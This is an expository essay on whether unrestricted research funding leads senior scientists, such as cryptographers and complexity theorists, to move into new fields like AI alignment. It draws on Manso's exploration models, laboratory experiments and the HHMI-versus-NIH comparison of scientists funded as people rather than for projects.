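# Unrestricted research funding and moves by established researchers into new fields, including AI alignment

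## What unrestricted funding is, and what counts as changing field

Unrestricted research funding is money that a scientist may spend on any research question. Most research money instead pays for work that the scientist has described in advance and reviewers have approved. Some foundations, companies and public agencies give money with few or no restrictions, on the theory that scientists who are free to choose will take more risks and try subjects they otherwise would not.

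The theory has practical implications for anyone who wants to bring experienced people into a young field. Suppose a funder wants a respected cryptographer, or a specialist in computational complexity (the study of how much computation different problems require), to work on AI alignment. The funder could give that person unrestricted money and hope they choose alignment, pay for a specific piece of alignment work, or offer a job. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) took the second approach with a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory. Unrestricted money preserves the researcher's independence, which has some value to people with a reputation to protect, but it also carries the largest risk that the funder gets no alignment work.

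### What alignment is, and why its funders want outsiders

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of the difficulty is in checking whether they do. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and hard training against any score tends to find ways to score well without doing the job. When a system is more capable than its supervisors, they may not notice these failures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, considers today's methods for training and controlling AI "likely insufficient" for future systems. Security researchers have long experience of opponents who search for the one gap in a defence, and complexity theorists have worked out how a weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger party that it does not trust. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at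 Berkeley, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, advise the institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. Both argue for provable guarantees, Goldwasser because AI systems attract deliberate attack and Lincoln because a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". OpenAI, which is contributing about £5.6 million to the fund, wants outside theory partly in case the methods now in favour stop working as models grow, when work based on different ideas would matter most.

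Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a separate reason to recruit senior researchers. It argues that as models improve, the scarce skill in AI research is framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often already have this skill. Resolution, a new alignment laboratory, similarly argues that theory is useful for deciding which lines of automated research to pursue. Both organisations are recruiting or funding such researchers. Their arguments explain the demand for them, but do not establish whether a good cryptographer makes a good alignment researcher.

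### Kinds of support

How much freedom funding gives a researcher depends more on who chooses the topic and how long the support lasts regardless of results than on whether it is called a "fellowship" or a "gift."

| Kind of support | Who chooses the topic | How long it lasts regardless of results |
|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The researcher proposes, reviewers approve | One grant term, often three or four years |
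| Targeted call | The funder sets the area, the researcher proposes within it | One grant term |
| People-based award | The researcher, usually within a field | One long term, often renewable after review |
| Fellowship | The researcher, sometimes within the funder's area | The fellowship term |
| Unrestricted gift | The researcher in law, often the funder in practice | No set term; the university keeps the money |
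| Prize | Nobody; the work already exists | The winner keeps the money |
| Tenure | The researcher | Usually until retirement |
| Job at a laboratory | Mostly the employer | The contract |

Complexity theorists in the United States usually fund their research through project grants from the National Science Foundation. NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), a call that covers algorithms and complexity, offers each project up to $1 million over at most four years, typically $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Many grants are smaller, with a median of $300,000 over three years across the 150 American universities with the most research money (Myers and Tham, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, 2023).

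Project grants can restrict researchers less in practice than on paper. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the mice that the technique made possible. By his own account, his NIH money would have come to "an abrupt end" had the data not arrived in time. He could therefore choose his topic in practice, but he had no protection if the choice turned out badly.

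A targeted call for proposals leaves researchers much less choice of topic. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, ran one in 2026 on the "science of trustworthy AI". It offered up to $1 million in a lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in an upper tier, for one to three years. The first selection criterion listed is fit with the funder's own research agenda.

People-based awards go to the researcher, who may change plans without permission. Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, received one that theorists know well, the Simons Investigator award, in 2023. Georgia Tech's *Professor Named Simons Investigator* says the award provides $150,000 a year for five years, may be renewed for five more, and does not tie him to any one project. The NIH's Pioneer Award also funds people rather than projects, but Azoulay and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that winners could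 not renew it and had to compete for ordinary project grants after five years. Scientists who know this from the start have reason to continue their old line of work.

Fellowships range from entirely unrestricted to fairly narrow. On its *MacArthur Fellows* page, the MacArthur Foundation promises money with no strings attached. Under the current terms, 20 people each receive $800,000 over five years, without applying or taking part in the selection (Pollard, 2026, *The MacArthur Foundation's 'genius' fellows*). AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, funds fellowships for work on AI. In 2025 it chose 21 early-career and seven senior fellows, who share more than $18 million over three years, according to Harvard's engineering school (Harvard SEAS, 2025).

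Unrestricted gifts cause the most confusion, because "unrestricted" describes the terms of the contract rather than the choice of topic. Google tells academics that these gifts carry no legal requirements once it has selected a project, but it considers only proposals in the areas it has listed. Opportunity Desk, a listings site, describes a 2026 Google call for research on quantum computing that pays up to $100,000 as an unrestricted gift. A winner who spent the money on something else would probably break no agreement, but could hardly count on a second gift. For the question of whether freedom leads researchers to change fields, this call counts as targeted funding.

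Prizes pay for work that already exists. Granted AI, a grants database, lists two AI2050 Prizes a year, of $10,000 each, for published philosophical work on AI. The hope of winning a prize may draw people to a topic, but the winner has no further obligations.

Tenure lasts longest and protects a professor's post through a change of topic, but it does not pay for students, equipment or computing. Schmidt Sciences' *Schmidt Science Polymaths Guidance for Nominating Partners* (2025) says that professors who have just received tenure have new freedom but lack resources and face pressure to go on producing in their established line. The Polymath award, for professors within three years of tenure, is meant to address this. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Schmidt Science Polymaths 2027* (2026) lists it at $500,000 a year for up to five years, with eight awards in 2025. Schmidt Sciences does not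 intend the money to replace grants for a recipient's mainstream work, so a Polymath may well still have to satisfy reviewers in the old field. Theorists need less than laboratory scientists, often little more than time and a few students, so for them tenure alone comes fairly close to unrestricted funding. Most tenured theorists have not taken up alignment, which weakly suggests that something other than money keeps them in their current fields.

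When researchers are hired, they and their employer agree on the topic. Anthropic took applications until 22 November 2026 for a Residency of six weeks to six months, open to professors in quantitative disciplines with no background in machine learning. Residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined and matched to their interests, and are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Six months at the top rate comes to $250,000, half of what a Polymath gets in one year. Philanthropists can also hire indirectly, by funding an organization that hires researchers. Resolution, for example, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring success and computing needs.

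### Free to change plans, within a field

An award can fund a person rather than a project and still keep that person in one discipline. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which employs its investigators for renewable seven-year terms, supports biological and biomedical science. The Simons award that Vempala holds is for theoretical computer science. Awards are limited in this way partly because funders have missions, and partly because choosing people without judging their plans requires selectors who can judge a track record, and those selectors are specialists. If the award is renewable, specialists will probably also judge the work done over the next five or seven years. An HHMI investigator who moved from biology to machine learning would have far more to explain to them than one who moved from one protein to another.

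A cryptographer or complexity theorist who proves theorems about how to supervise an AI system is arguably still doing theoretical computer science rather than changing field, and could do this work on a Simons award.

### Three sizes of move

"Changing field" covers moves of very different sizes. A complexity theorist who finishes one proof that a problem has no fast solution and begins another has a new project. Turning to cryptography would be a new topic within the same discipline, because many of the methods carry over and old colleagues can still judge the results. Taking up experimental neuroscience would mean a new discipline, with different training and different standards for what makes a good question. For a theorist, alignment may be a new topic, if the work is proving theorems about weak checkers and strong models, or something close to a new discipline, if it involves learning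 to train language models and run experiments on them.

Publication data allow finer measures, such as how far the references in a new paper overlap with those in its author's earlier ones. The coarse division is enough to identify a common mistake, citing studies of small moves as evidence about large ones. Azoulay and colleagues describe research showing that HHMI investigators' papers had more novel keywords than those of comparable NIH-funded scientists, and that the keywords were more likely to change after appointment. Everyone in that comparison worked in the life sciences and stayed in the sample as a life scientist. Myers and Tham's survey of professors offered the option "Pursue projects less related to your current work", which a respondent could choose while thinking only of their next paper. Myers and Tham also sum up the HHMI research as finding that its awardees are more likely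 "to change the direction of their science". That summary is fair, but a reader thinking about cryptographers could easily mistake it for evidence about much larger moves.

The Polymath programme's rules have the same ambiguity. They require a "disciplinary or methodological shift", so a chemist who stays in chemistry but learns machine learning could qualify.

### Four claims

Enthusiasm for free money usually bundles together several claims that need separate evidence.

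- Willingness: free money makes researchers readier to take risks.
- Movement: they then change field.
- Destination: they go to the field where the funder hopes to see them.
- Quality: the work they do there is good.

When HHMI lengthened its terms from five years to seven, it made the willingness claim, saying that stable support lets researchers "take more risk" (quoted in Myers and Tham). Schmidt Sciences, with the Polymaths, also counts on recipients moving into new fields. Neither organisation needs the destination claim, since HHMI is content with bold biology and Schmidt Sciences lets the professor choose the new field. An alignment funder does need it, because recipients have to choose alignment. A cryptographer with unrestricted funding might take bigger risks within cryptography, leave for quantum computing, or move to alignment and write weak papers. Each outcome is consistent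 with some of the claims, but in each case the funder's plan would fail. If each of the four claims had an even chance of holding for a given recipient once the ones before it held, one award in sixteen would yield good alignment work.

### Treatment and selection

A clear difference between people with and without an award may have little to do with the money. A treatment effect is a change that the award causes in its recipients. A selection effect is a difference that comes from who seeks or gets the award.

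Comparing Polymaths with other professors can overstate the effect of the award, because Schmidt Sciences accepts only people who have already published in more than one field and have a plan for a further shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of eight Polymaths publish in a new field within five years, compared with one in ten of all recently tenured professors. If five of the eight would have moved without the award, then the award caused one of the eight to move, and selection accounts for the rest of the gap.

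Myers and Tham asked professors about hypothetical grants of random size and length. They concluded that a grant's design affects who seeks the money more than how recipients use it, and they suspect that this is often the case.

Selection can still serve a funder if it picks professors who want to change fields but cannot afford to, rather than those who would move anyway or would never move. Schmidt Sciences tries to find such people by requiring that nominees show a need for more funding and have not already begun the shift. It is hard to tell from the outside whether this works. Random assignment would remove that problem, and Azoulay and colleagues wanted the NIH to use it to test changes in its funding rules. Without random assignment, applicants who narrowly missed an award are a much better comparison group than professors in general. The Polymath programme should have plenty of them,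 since it turns down more than nine applicants in ten.

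## Why freedom to choose might change what researchers work on

Unrestricted funding could change what scientists work on. It may let them survive an early failure, set their own agenda, start work without first convincing a panel, or be secure enough to do whatever they most enjoy. One award could do all of these at once, but each has different implications for who would move to a new field, how long they would stay and what terms a funder should offer.

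### The price of an early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled a worker who chooses in each period whether to use a known method (exploitation), try a new one (exploration) or idle. Manso assumes that the new method looks worse at the start, but that a single success would make it look better than the known one. Exploring is therefore expected to produce less now, but it may teach the worker something useful for later. That knowledge is worth more when more periods remain.

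Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's established method succeeds 50% of the time. A new method is either good, succeeding 90% of the time, or poor, succeeding 10% of the time, and the researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that it is good. The chance of success on the first try is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. After a success, the researcher would be about 79% confident that the method is good, and the chance of success on the next try would rise to about 73.5%. After a failure, it would fall to about 14%. The researcher therefore tries the new method once, keeps using it if it succeeds, and otherwise returns to the established one.

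Exploring lowers the chance of success in the first period from 0.5 to 0.34, a loss of 0.16. In each later period, there is a 34% chance that the researcher is using the new method, with a 0.735 chance of success, and a 66% chance that they are back on the old one, with a 0.5 chance. That averages 0.58, a gain of 0.08 per period. Two later periods make up for the initial loss, so exploring breaks even over three periods and is ahead over five.

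| Situation | Expected successes from exploring | From staying with the known method |
|---|---|---|
| Five periods, secure funding | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| Five periods, funding ends after a first-period failure | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| Five periods, no news of results, so no reason to go back | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| Five periods, the first spent retraining | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| Eleven periods, the first spent retraining | 5.56 | 5.50 |

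If the funder stops paying after a first-period failure, both choices lose value, but exploring the new method loses more because it fails in the first period 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the safe choice. The safe choice then becomes the better one, even though the researcher's view of the new method hasn't changed.

Feedback matters just as much. A researcher who cannot tell whether the new method is working cannot know when to give up, and five periods at a 0.34 chance of success yield only 1.70 successes on average. Manso proves more generally that an employer who knows more than the worker about how things are going must share that information if the worker is to explore. This may be the hardest condition for a newcomer to a young field to meet, because few people there can judge a first result and the newcomer's old colleagues may not be able to either.

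Retraining has the largest effect on the break-even point. If the researcher produces nothing in the first period and tries the new method in the second, the initial loss grows from 0.16 to 0.66. Recovering that loss at 0.08 per period takes more than eight further periods, which moves the break-even point from three periods to eleven. A period is the time it takes to try something and see whether it works. If that is a year, eleven periods are longer than two full terms of a Simons award. A funder who counted the retraining period as a failure would rule out exploration altogether.

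The result is sensitive to how much the researcher values success in each field. If they valued each success in the new field twice as much as one in the old field, exploring would be worthwhile within three periods, even with retraining. Persuading a researcher that the new problems matter more could therefore encourage exploration as much as guaranteeing them another eight years.

### Paying someone to explore

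Manso mainly asks how an employer can pay for exploration without seeing which method the worker uses. A bonus for success in the first period encourages the worker to use the known method, which is more likely to earn it. The cheapest contract that gets the worker to explore pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second, whatever happened in the first, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

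When exploration is risky enough and the known method is tempting, the employer should even pay for early failure. In the example above, a worker who explores is 1.32 times as likely to fail in the first period as one who plays safe. Both have a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row, so two successes don't show which method the worker chose, and early failure is better evidence that the worker tried something new.

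Short contracts are bad at encouraging exploration. If an employer can reward only the current period, researchers tend to use known methods when paid for success and to idle when paid for failure. The employer then has to pay more to get exploration, and under some conditions no series of short contracts will produce it. Manso therefore stresses long commitments, such as tenure. The effect of threatening dismissal is less clear, because the threat discourages idling as well as exploring. For senior scientists with long records of hard work, playing safe is probably a bigger worry than idling.

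A promise to tolerate failure also has to be credible. Manso retells the case of Bank of America, which set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team was trying to win over the rest of the bank, and its leader said, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." A scientist with an unrestricted grant may have the same worry about the colleagues who will review their next grant application.

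An unrestricted gift provides only part of what Manso's contract does. It lets recipients fail early without losing their funding, but the funder doesn't reward late success and may not tell them how the work is going. The reward may come instead from reputation or, as at HHMI, from a renewal decision at the end of a long term. Without either, the gift is closer to a fixed wage.

### Freedom does not choose the field

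Manso's worker has only one new method to try, whereas a cryptographer who is free to change fields has many to choose from. Suppose quantum computing has the odds in the example, and alignment has the same odds except that the researcher puts its chance of going well at 25% instead of 30%. Over five secure periods, the researcher can expect 2.50 successes from staying in cryptography, 2.54 from moving to alignment, and 2.66 from moving to quantum computing. The funder's tolerance then leads the researcher to try a new field, as intended, but that field is quantum computing rather than alignment.

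*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models academia as a binding promise to let scientists choose their own projects. In the model, scientists accept lower pay in return for this freedom, but they may use it on work that interests them and has little value to anyone else. A firm pays them more and can decide what they work on.

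Whether it is better to direct scientists or let them choose their own work depends on how close the research is to a finished product. In one illustration, a drug worth $10 billion requires ten successful stages of research. At the last stage, wages are tiny compared with the drug's value, so it is worth paying more for scientists the firm can direct. At the first stage, with perhaps one chance in a thousand that the remaining nine will succeed, a success is worth only about $10 million. If a directed scientist costs $200,000 a year and a free one $100,000, it may be better to hire free scientists and accept that some will work on something else.

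For evidence of the wage difference, Aghion and colleagues draw on a study by the economist Scott Stern, who compared the job offers that individual biology PhDs received and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. By a rough test, a funder with a fixed budget who values only work on its own subject would get more of that work from researchers who choose their own topics only if some 70–80% of them would choose the subject anyway. Few alignment funders could expect that from cryptographers. But Aghion and colleagues point out that some scientists would refuse a directed job at any wage, and the test is too harsh in leaving out these scientists, whom a funder can hire only by offering freedom.

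Funding more people may not help much either. Aghion and colleagues assume that scientists working on the same stage share the same preferences, reasoning that most scientists find some kinds of research more fun than others. If complexity theorists generally find alignment less appealing than their present problems, twenty of them could receive unrestricted grants and all choose not to work on it. Small incentives could still help. In an extension of the model, a modest reward for working on the useful problem persuades scientists who only mildly dislike it, but not the others. Rewards large enough to persuade everyone cost more than hiring people and telling them what to do.

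In another version of the model, a scientist who leaves the main line of research sometimes starts a new one that a firm focused on near-term returns would never have begun. This benefits a funder with broad interests, but it benefits an alignment funder only if the new research is relevant to alignment.

### Convincing a panel beforehand

Unrestricted money also frees scientists from proposal review. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argue that reviewing proposals and reviewing finished work push scientists towards different questions. Gross describes the value of an experiment as the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A panel reviewing a proposal has to estimate those probabilities itself, while reviewers of finished work already know the result.

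Suppose most of a field gives a conjecture a 10% chance of being true, while one researcher gives it 60% for reasons that are hard to convey on paper. A panel reviewing the researcher's proposal would expect a dull result nine times in ten. The researcher expects a surprising result more often than not and is willing to be judged on the outcome. A system that reviews only finished work lets the researcher act on that belief. Newcomers to a field may hold more such beliefs than its established members do, so proposal review could be a particular obstacle to people changing fields, although the panel may be right to doubt a confident newcomer.

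Some evidence suggests that reviewers penalise risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock comments on grant proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did. Applicants seem to anticipate this. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, which compared five project grants with three Dutch Spinoza prizes, found that applicants for the project grants assumed panels would be conservative and included risky elements only where they could fail without endangering the rest of the project.

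However, scientists may be less conservative than the system they work in. Funding agencies typically average reviewers' scores, which hurts a proposal that some reviewers love and others dislike. *Choose Your Moments* reports an experiment in which biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed more. The preference was stronger among those with the most expertise in a proposal's subject, and it weakened but did not disappear as budgets tightened. If averaging is the main problem, an agency could fix part of it while still requiring proposals.

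Even without proposals, researchers would have another reason to avoid risky projects. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) starts from the fact that other scientists can see what a researcher publishes but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took, so they can't tell whether a project failed because it was bold or because the researcher was lazy. To encourage effort, the scientific community gives greater rewards to researchers who publish, which penalises anyone whose risky project fails. In a numerical example, the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves produce about 19% less science than the possible maximum. Higher rewards for major discoveries would close the gap, but would expose scientists to so much career risk that they would be worse off.

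An unrestricted grant covers a researcher's costs but doesn't protect their reputation if the work fails. Gross and Bergstrom find that if the scientific community could observe effort, it could protect people who worked hard but were unlucky, and rewards would no longer discourage risk. A funder who follows a recipient's work closely might offer some of that protection by vouching for a serious attempt that failed. The model covers a single project and treats all scientists as alike, so it cannot show how much a senior researcher's long record already protects them. Myers and Tham found that longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones, which suggests that long grants and job security work best together.

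### Doing more of what one enjoys

Economists call it a wealth effect when people who become richer buy more of what they like. For a scientist, one of those things is time for enjoyable research rather than work that brings in the next grant or promotion. This effect does not depend on risk. A mathematician who has always wanted to study biology, and knows that the results will be minor, might still do it once money and standing are secure.

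The pay cuts in Stern's data suggest the effect could be sizeable, since scientists who give up a fifth of their salary for freedom would presumably choose more of it if they had more money. Manso also allows for workers who need less encouragement to explore because they dislike monotony or enjoy learning new methods. But the same effect can keep researchers in their current field. Many cryptographers chose cryptography because they like it, and a richer cryptographer may do more of it, or work less.

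The wealth effect is also the least reassuring mechanism for a funder who cares about results. Researchers who explore in Manso's model leave a new field when it looks unpromising, but those who moved because they enjoy it still have reason to stay.

### A lemonade stand with 20 periods

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's ideas in a laboratory. They recruited 379 people at Harvard Business School, most of whom ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods under one of several randomly assigned pay schemes. In each period, players chose a location, a price, a colour, and the sugar and lemon content, which allowed more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed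 a very different recipe. After each period, players saw their profits and one hint from customers.

One group received a fixed wage. Another received half of its profits throughout, which is ordinary performance pay. An "exploration" group received half of its profits from the last ten periods only, so early failures did not reduce its pay. Two further groups had the exploration scheme, but their game would end halfway if early profits fell below a threshold that players could reach without exploring. One of these two groups would receive a severance payment if that happened.

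| Pay scheme | Early choices away from the business district | Players at the best location in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration pay | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Performance pay | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration pay with threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with severance pay | 59% | 65% |

Exploration pay had a large and statistically clear advantage over both the fixed wage and performance pay. The advantage held up when Ederer and Manso showed 70 other players both performance pay and exploration pay and had them roll a die to determine which they got. This made it unlikely that players were reading their contract as a hint about the best strategy. The benefit of severance is less certain. The final-period figures leave out players whose games had ended early, and among all players at the halfway point, severance made no statistically significant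 difference to whether they had found the school.

The fixed-wage group is the most informative about unrestricted funding, because its members' pay didn't depend on their performance. They found the best location more often than the group on performance pay, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also put in less effort than the group on exploration pay. Fewer of them kept careful records (55% against 82%), and they spent less time on each decision (about 24 seconds against 31). These results therefore support protection from failure combined with a later reward much more strongly than protection alone.

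A second experiment, with 30 people at UCLA, matched Manso's model more closely. Players could stay at home at no cost, pay a little to prospect a mountain that yielded gold half the time, or pay more for one that was either always rich or always empty. When this last mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under exploration pay, nine under performance pay and three under a fixed wage. When the chance was only 5%, 17 of those on exploration pay stayed at home and performance pay earned the employer more, so delayed rewards work poorly when the new option seems very unlikely to succeed.

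Both experiments probably overstate how easily professors would change fields. A session lasted about an hour, the lemonade players earned $24 on average, and they could move a stand from the business district to the school without getting a new degree or disappointing colleagues. But scientists usually care about their work for its own sake and can gain a reputation from later success, so a professor on a fixed income may work considerably harder than a player on a fixed wage.

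### Where the explanations disagree

Any of these mechanisms can lead a researcher to a new field, so counting moves after an award will not show which one was responsible. But they lead to different predictions about who will respond, which terms of the award will matter, and what will happen when the new work goes badly.

| Mechanism | Who should respond most | Which terms matter most | After a failure in the new field |
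|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of failure | People who would lose their funding after a bad spell | A long guaranteed period and a later reward | They go back |
| Control of the agenda | People whose interests differ from their funder's | Freedom to choose the topic | They follow their next interest |
| No review of proposals | People who disagree with most of their field | No need for advance approval | They stay only if still convinced |
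| Wealth effect | People doing work they would rather not do | The amount of money or security | They stay if they enjoy it |

A large prize late in a career is a good test of the wealth effect. It guarantees no further research funding and offers no reward for later success, so on Manso's account it should have little effect unless its prestige protects the winner from the consequences of failure. If winners still move into a variety of other subjects and publish less, enjoyment is the more natural explanation. An award that leads to both more failures and more major successes fits his account better, especially if recipients whose new work fails return to their old field.

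Small grants that require no proposal offer another way to test whether review panels or retraining is the main obstacle. If it is panels, even a year of modest funding should let scientists pursue ideas they already had but could not get approved. If it is retraining, the same grant should achieve almost nothing, and only long-term support, or help that shortens the retraining, would make a difference.

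The mechanisms also suggest different ways to attract researchers with unrestricted funding to alignment. If these researchers weigh their odds of success, a funder can improve those odds by providing well-posed problems and quick, expert feedback on early attempts. If they follow their enjoyment, they would need to find the problems attractive in their own right, and a longer grant would not make up for a lack of interest.

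## Comparisons of scientists funded as people and scientists funded for projects

The best-known test of Manso's ideas outside the laboratory comes from American biomedical research, where HHMI and the NIH fund similar scientists on very different terms. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that HHMI investigators went on to produce far more highly cited work than comparable scientists with NIH grants. Advocates of funding "people, not projects" rely heavily on this result. When the blog Nintil examined the study, it had more than 400 citations, but Nintil could not find a citing publication that tried to find flaws in it.

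### Two groups of biologists

HHMI appointed 73 of the scientists in the study between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes for promising young researchers in the life sciences. The final analysis used 69 of the HHMI scientists and 348 of the prize winners.

HHMI's terms came close to the contract that Manso recommends. Appointments then ran for five years, and investigators regarded the first review as lax. Reviewers cared more about whether an investigator had started new projects with uncertain payoffs than about what those projects had achieved. Azoulay and colleagues checked the renewal decisions and found that they depended much more on performance at the second review than at the first. HHMI gives investigators who lose their appointment two more years of funding to wind down. Nintil puts the renewal rate above 80% and the median length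 of support at 16 years.

The NIH grants in the comparison were shorter and less forgiving. Azoulay and colleagues say that an R01, the NIH's standard project grant, typically lasts three years. Nintil objects that fewer than one in ten R01s are now that short and that most last about five years. The study's grant data go back to 1960, so the difference it describes is probably larger than the one a biologist would face today.

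Many scientists also have both kinds of funding. HHMI pays an investigator's salary and some research costs, but not for every extra member of the laboratory, so investigators keep applying to the NIH. Feng Zhang, known for work on gene editing, became an HHMI investigator in 2018 and received R01 grants in 2019 and 2020. Such an investigator has a secure income but still has to persuade project reviewers in the same field.

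### How the comparison works

When HHMI chose its investigators, they had already published an average of 1.31 times as many papers as the prize winners, and 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% by citations. A simple comparison of the two groups' later work would therefore have included a large selection effect.

Azoulay and colleagues first tried to make the groups more alike by weighting them. Senior HHMI administrators told them that the institute looks for scientists who have become independent of their mentors and can run a laboratory. The researchers measured independence by counting highly cited papers on which the scientist was the last author, the place biologists usually give to the head of the laboratory. They measured the ability to run a laboratory by the amount of NIH money the scientist had won. They used these figures, along with gender, degree, type of laboratory and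 career age, to estimate each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment. Prize winners with a higher estimated chance then counted for more in the comparison.

They also compared changes rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, investigators went from two top papers a year to four after appointment, while the weighted prize winners went from two to three. The investigators' output grew by a factor of 2 and the prize winners' by a factor of 1.5, so the estimated effect of appointment would be 2/1.5, or a 33% increase. This estimate is right only if, without the appointment, the investigators' output would have grown at the same rate as the prize winners'.

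### More papers, more hits and more flops

By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% by about 97%. It also raised the number of flops by 35%. Azoulay and colleagues define a flop as a paper that was cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

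The two groups did not diverge in the first years. This is consistent with the time it takes to retrain, but a laboratory's first papers after any award also mostly report work it began earlier. Either way, a funder who looked for results after two years might have concluded that the appointments had made no difference.

Azoulay and colleagues put particular weight on the flops. They argue that if HHMI had merely picked brilliant people and taken credit for their success, it would be hard to explain why those people also failed more often. But flops rose by 35% while output rose by 39%, and a laboratory that published 39% more papers of the same quality would have had 39% more flops. As a share of all papers, flops stayed about level (1.35 ÷ 1.39 is 0.97), while top papers rose by roughly two-fifths (1.97 ÷ 1.39 is 1.42). Scientists who were only taking bigger risks should have seen both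 shares rise. The level share of flops is still some evidence of boldness, since a group that was improving across the board should have seen that share fall, but it is weaker evidence than the 35% figure suggests.

The size of the increase in top papers is also in doubt. Nintil points out that the 97% estimate comes from the version of the method that Azoulay and colleagues consider more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. Their simpler difference-in-differences estimate is 43%, which would still be a large effect for a funding programme but is less than half the figure people usually quote.

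### How far the investigators moved

Azoulay and colleagues tested whether HHMI investigators changed direction by comparing the standard subject terms that librarians had assigned to each scientist's earlier and later papers. The overlap was only about 10% lower for HHMI investigators than for the prize winners. If half the terms on a typical prize winner's later papers had also appeared on earlier ones, the figure for a typical investigator would be 45%.

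A scientist can easily produce a change of that size without leaving a specialty. A biologist who follows the same protein from yeast into mice, or adopts a new imaging method, will pick up new terms. The same average could result from a few people moving a long way or many moving a little, so some scientists could have made bigger moves, but only within the life sciences. For a cryptographer, the average change might be equivalent to switching from one family of encryption schemes to another.

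The study's other measures of direction gave mixed results. The study estimates that other scientists cited the investigators' work in a wider range of journals, which suggests that it reached people outside their specialties. It also found that the investigators' subject terms were newer, but Nintil doubts this because the difference was only about 0.027 years, or ten days, and was not statistically significant in the simpler version of the analysis.

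Some of the change may have come from HHMI's own preference for novelty. Investigators had a reason to start risky new projects because the first review checked whether they had done so. An unrestricted gift would not give them that reason. Nintil also reports a second-hand story of an investigator who quit because HHMI pushed newer and fancier tools than the work needed. One anecdote is weak evidence, but in the Pioneer Award evaluation described below, expert reviewers rated HHMI investigators' papers higher for using unproven or difficult techniques.

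Students could be another source of new subjects. HHMI laboratories trained nearly five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues think adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers probably seek out HHMI laboratories. If these newcomers bring their own ideas, the professor's subject terms will change even if the professor's interests do not. This possibility would be encouraging for an alignment funder, because good students who already care about alignment might draw a professor into the field when money alone would not.

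### Would they have done it anyway?

The study's conclusions depend on its having accounted for everything that made HHMI choose one scientist over another. HHMI interviews its finalists, so it learns things about them that a publication list does not show. If the interviewers could tell who was about to do remarkable work, those scientists would have outperformed the prize winners even without an HHMI appointment.

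Azoulay and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that HHMI picked scientists who were already more inclined to explore, but they give three reasons to doubt it. Before the appointments, the two groups were very similar in the novelty of their topics and in the range of journals that cited them. The panels that award early-career prizes draw on the same sort of people as HHMI's panels, which are unlikely to be better at spotting scientists who are "itching to branch out". Finally, scientists could not apply to HHMI themselves at the time, and universities could nominate very few, which made it harder for adventurous scientists to select themselves.

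Nintil finds the last argument weak, because a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate creative people anyway. Scientists now apply directly, so self-selection would be a bigger problem in a study of recent appointments. Nintil's main objection is that the model of HHMI's choices explains only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. This matters only if the other 84% reflects real differences between the scientists. If HHMI chose more or less at random among equally good candidates, the unexplained variation would make the comparison fairer. Nintil bets that the choices were not random, which seems likely to be at least partly right given how much effort HHMI puts into them.

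An analogy with fund managers shows how the error could arise. Among the hundred investment funds with the best returns over the past five years, some have skilled managers and others have been lucky, and their records look the same. Over the next five years, the skilled managers keep doing well while the lucky ones fall back to average. If HHMI's interviews could pick out the skilled scientists, then weighting the prize winners by their past record would have favoured some who had only been lucky. Nintil sees signs of this in the study's graphs, where the investigators' output of top papers was already rising and the prize winners' output fell for reasons the study does not explain.

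The unadjusted figures also show a smaller change than the headline estimate.

| HHMI investigators' average as a multiple of the prize winners' | Before appointment | By end of career |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

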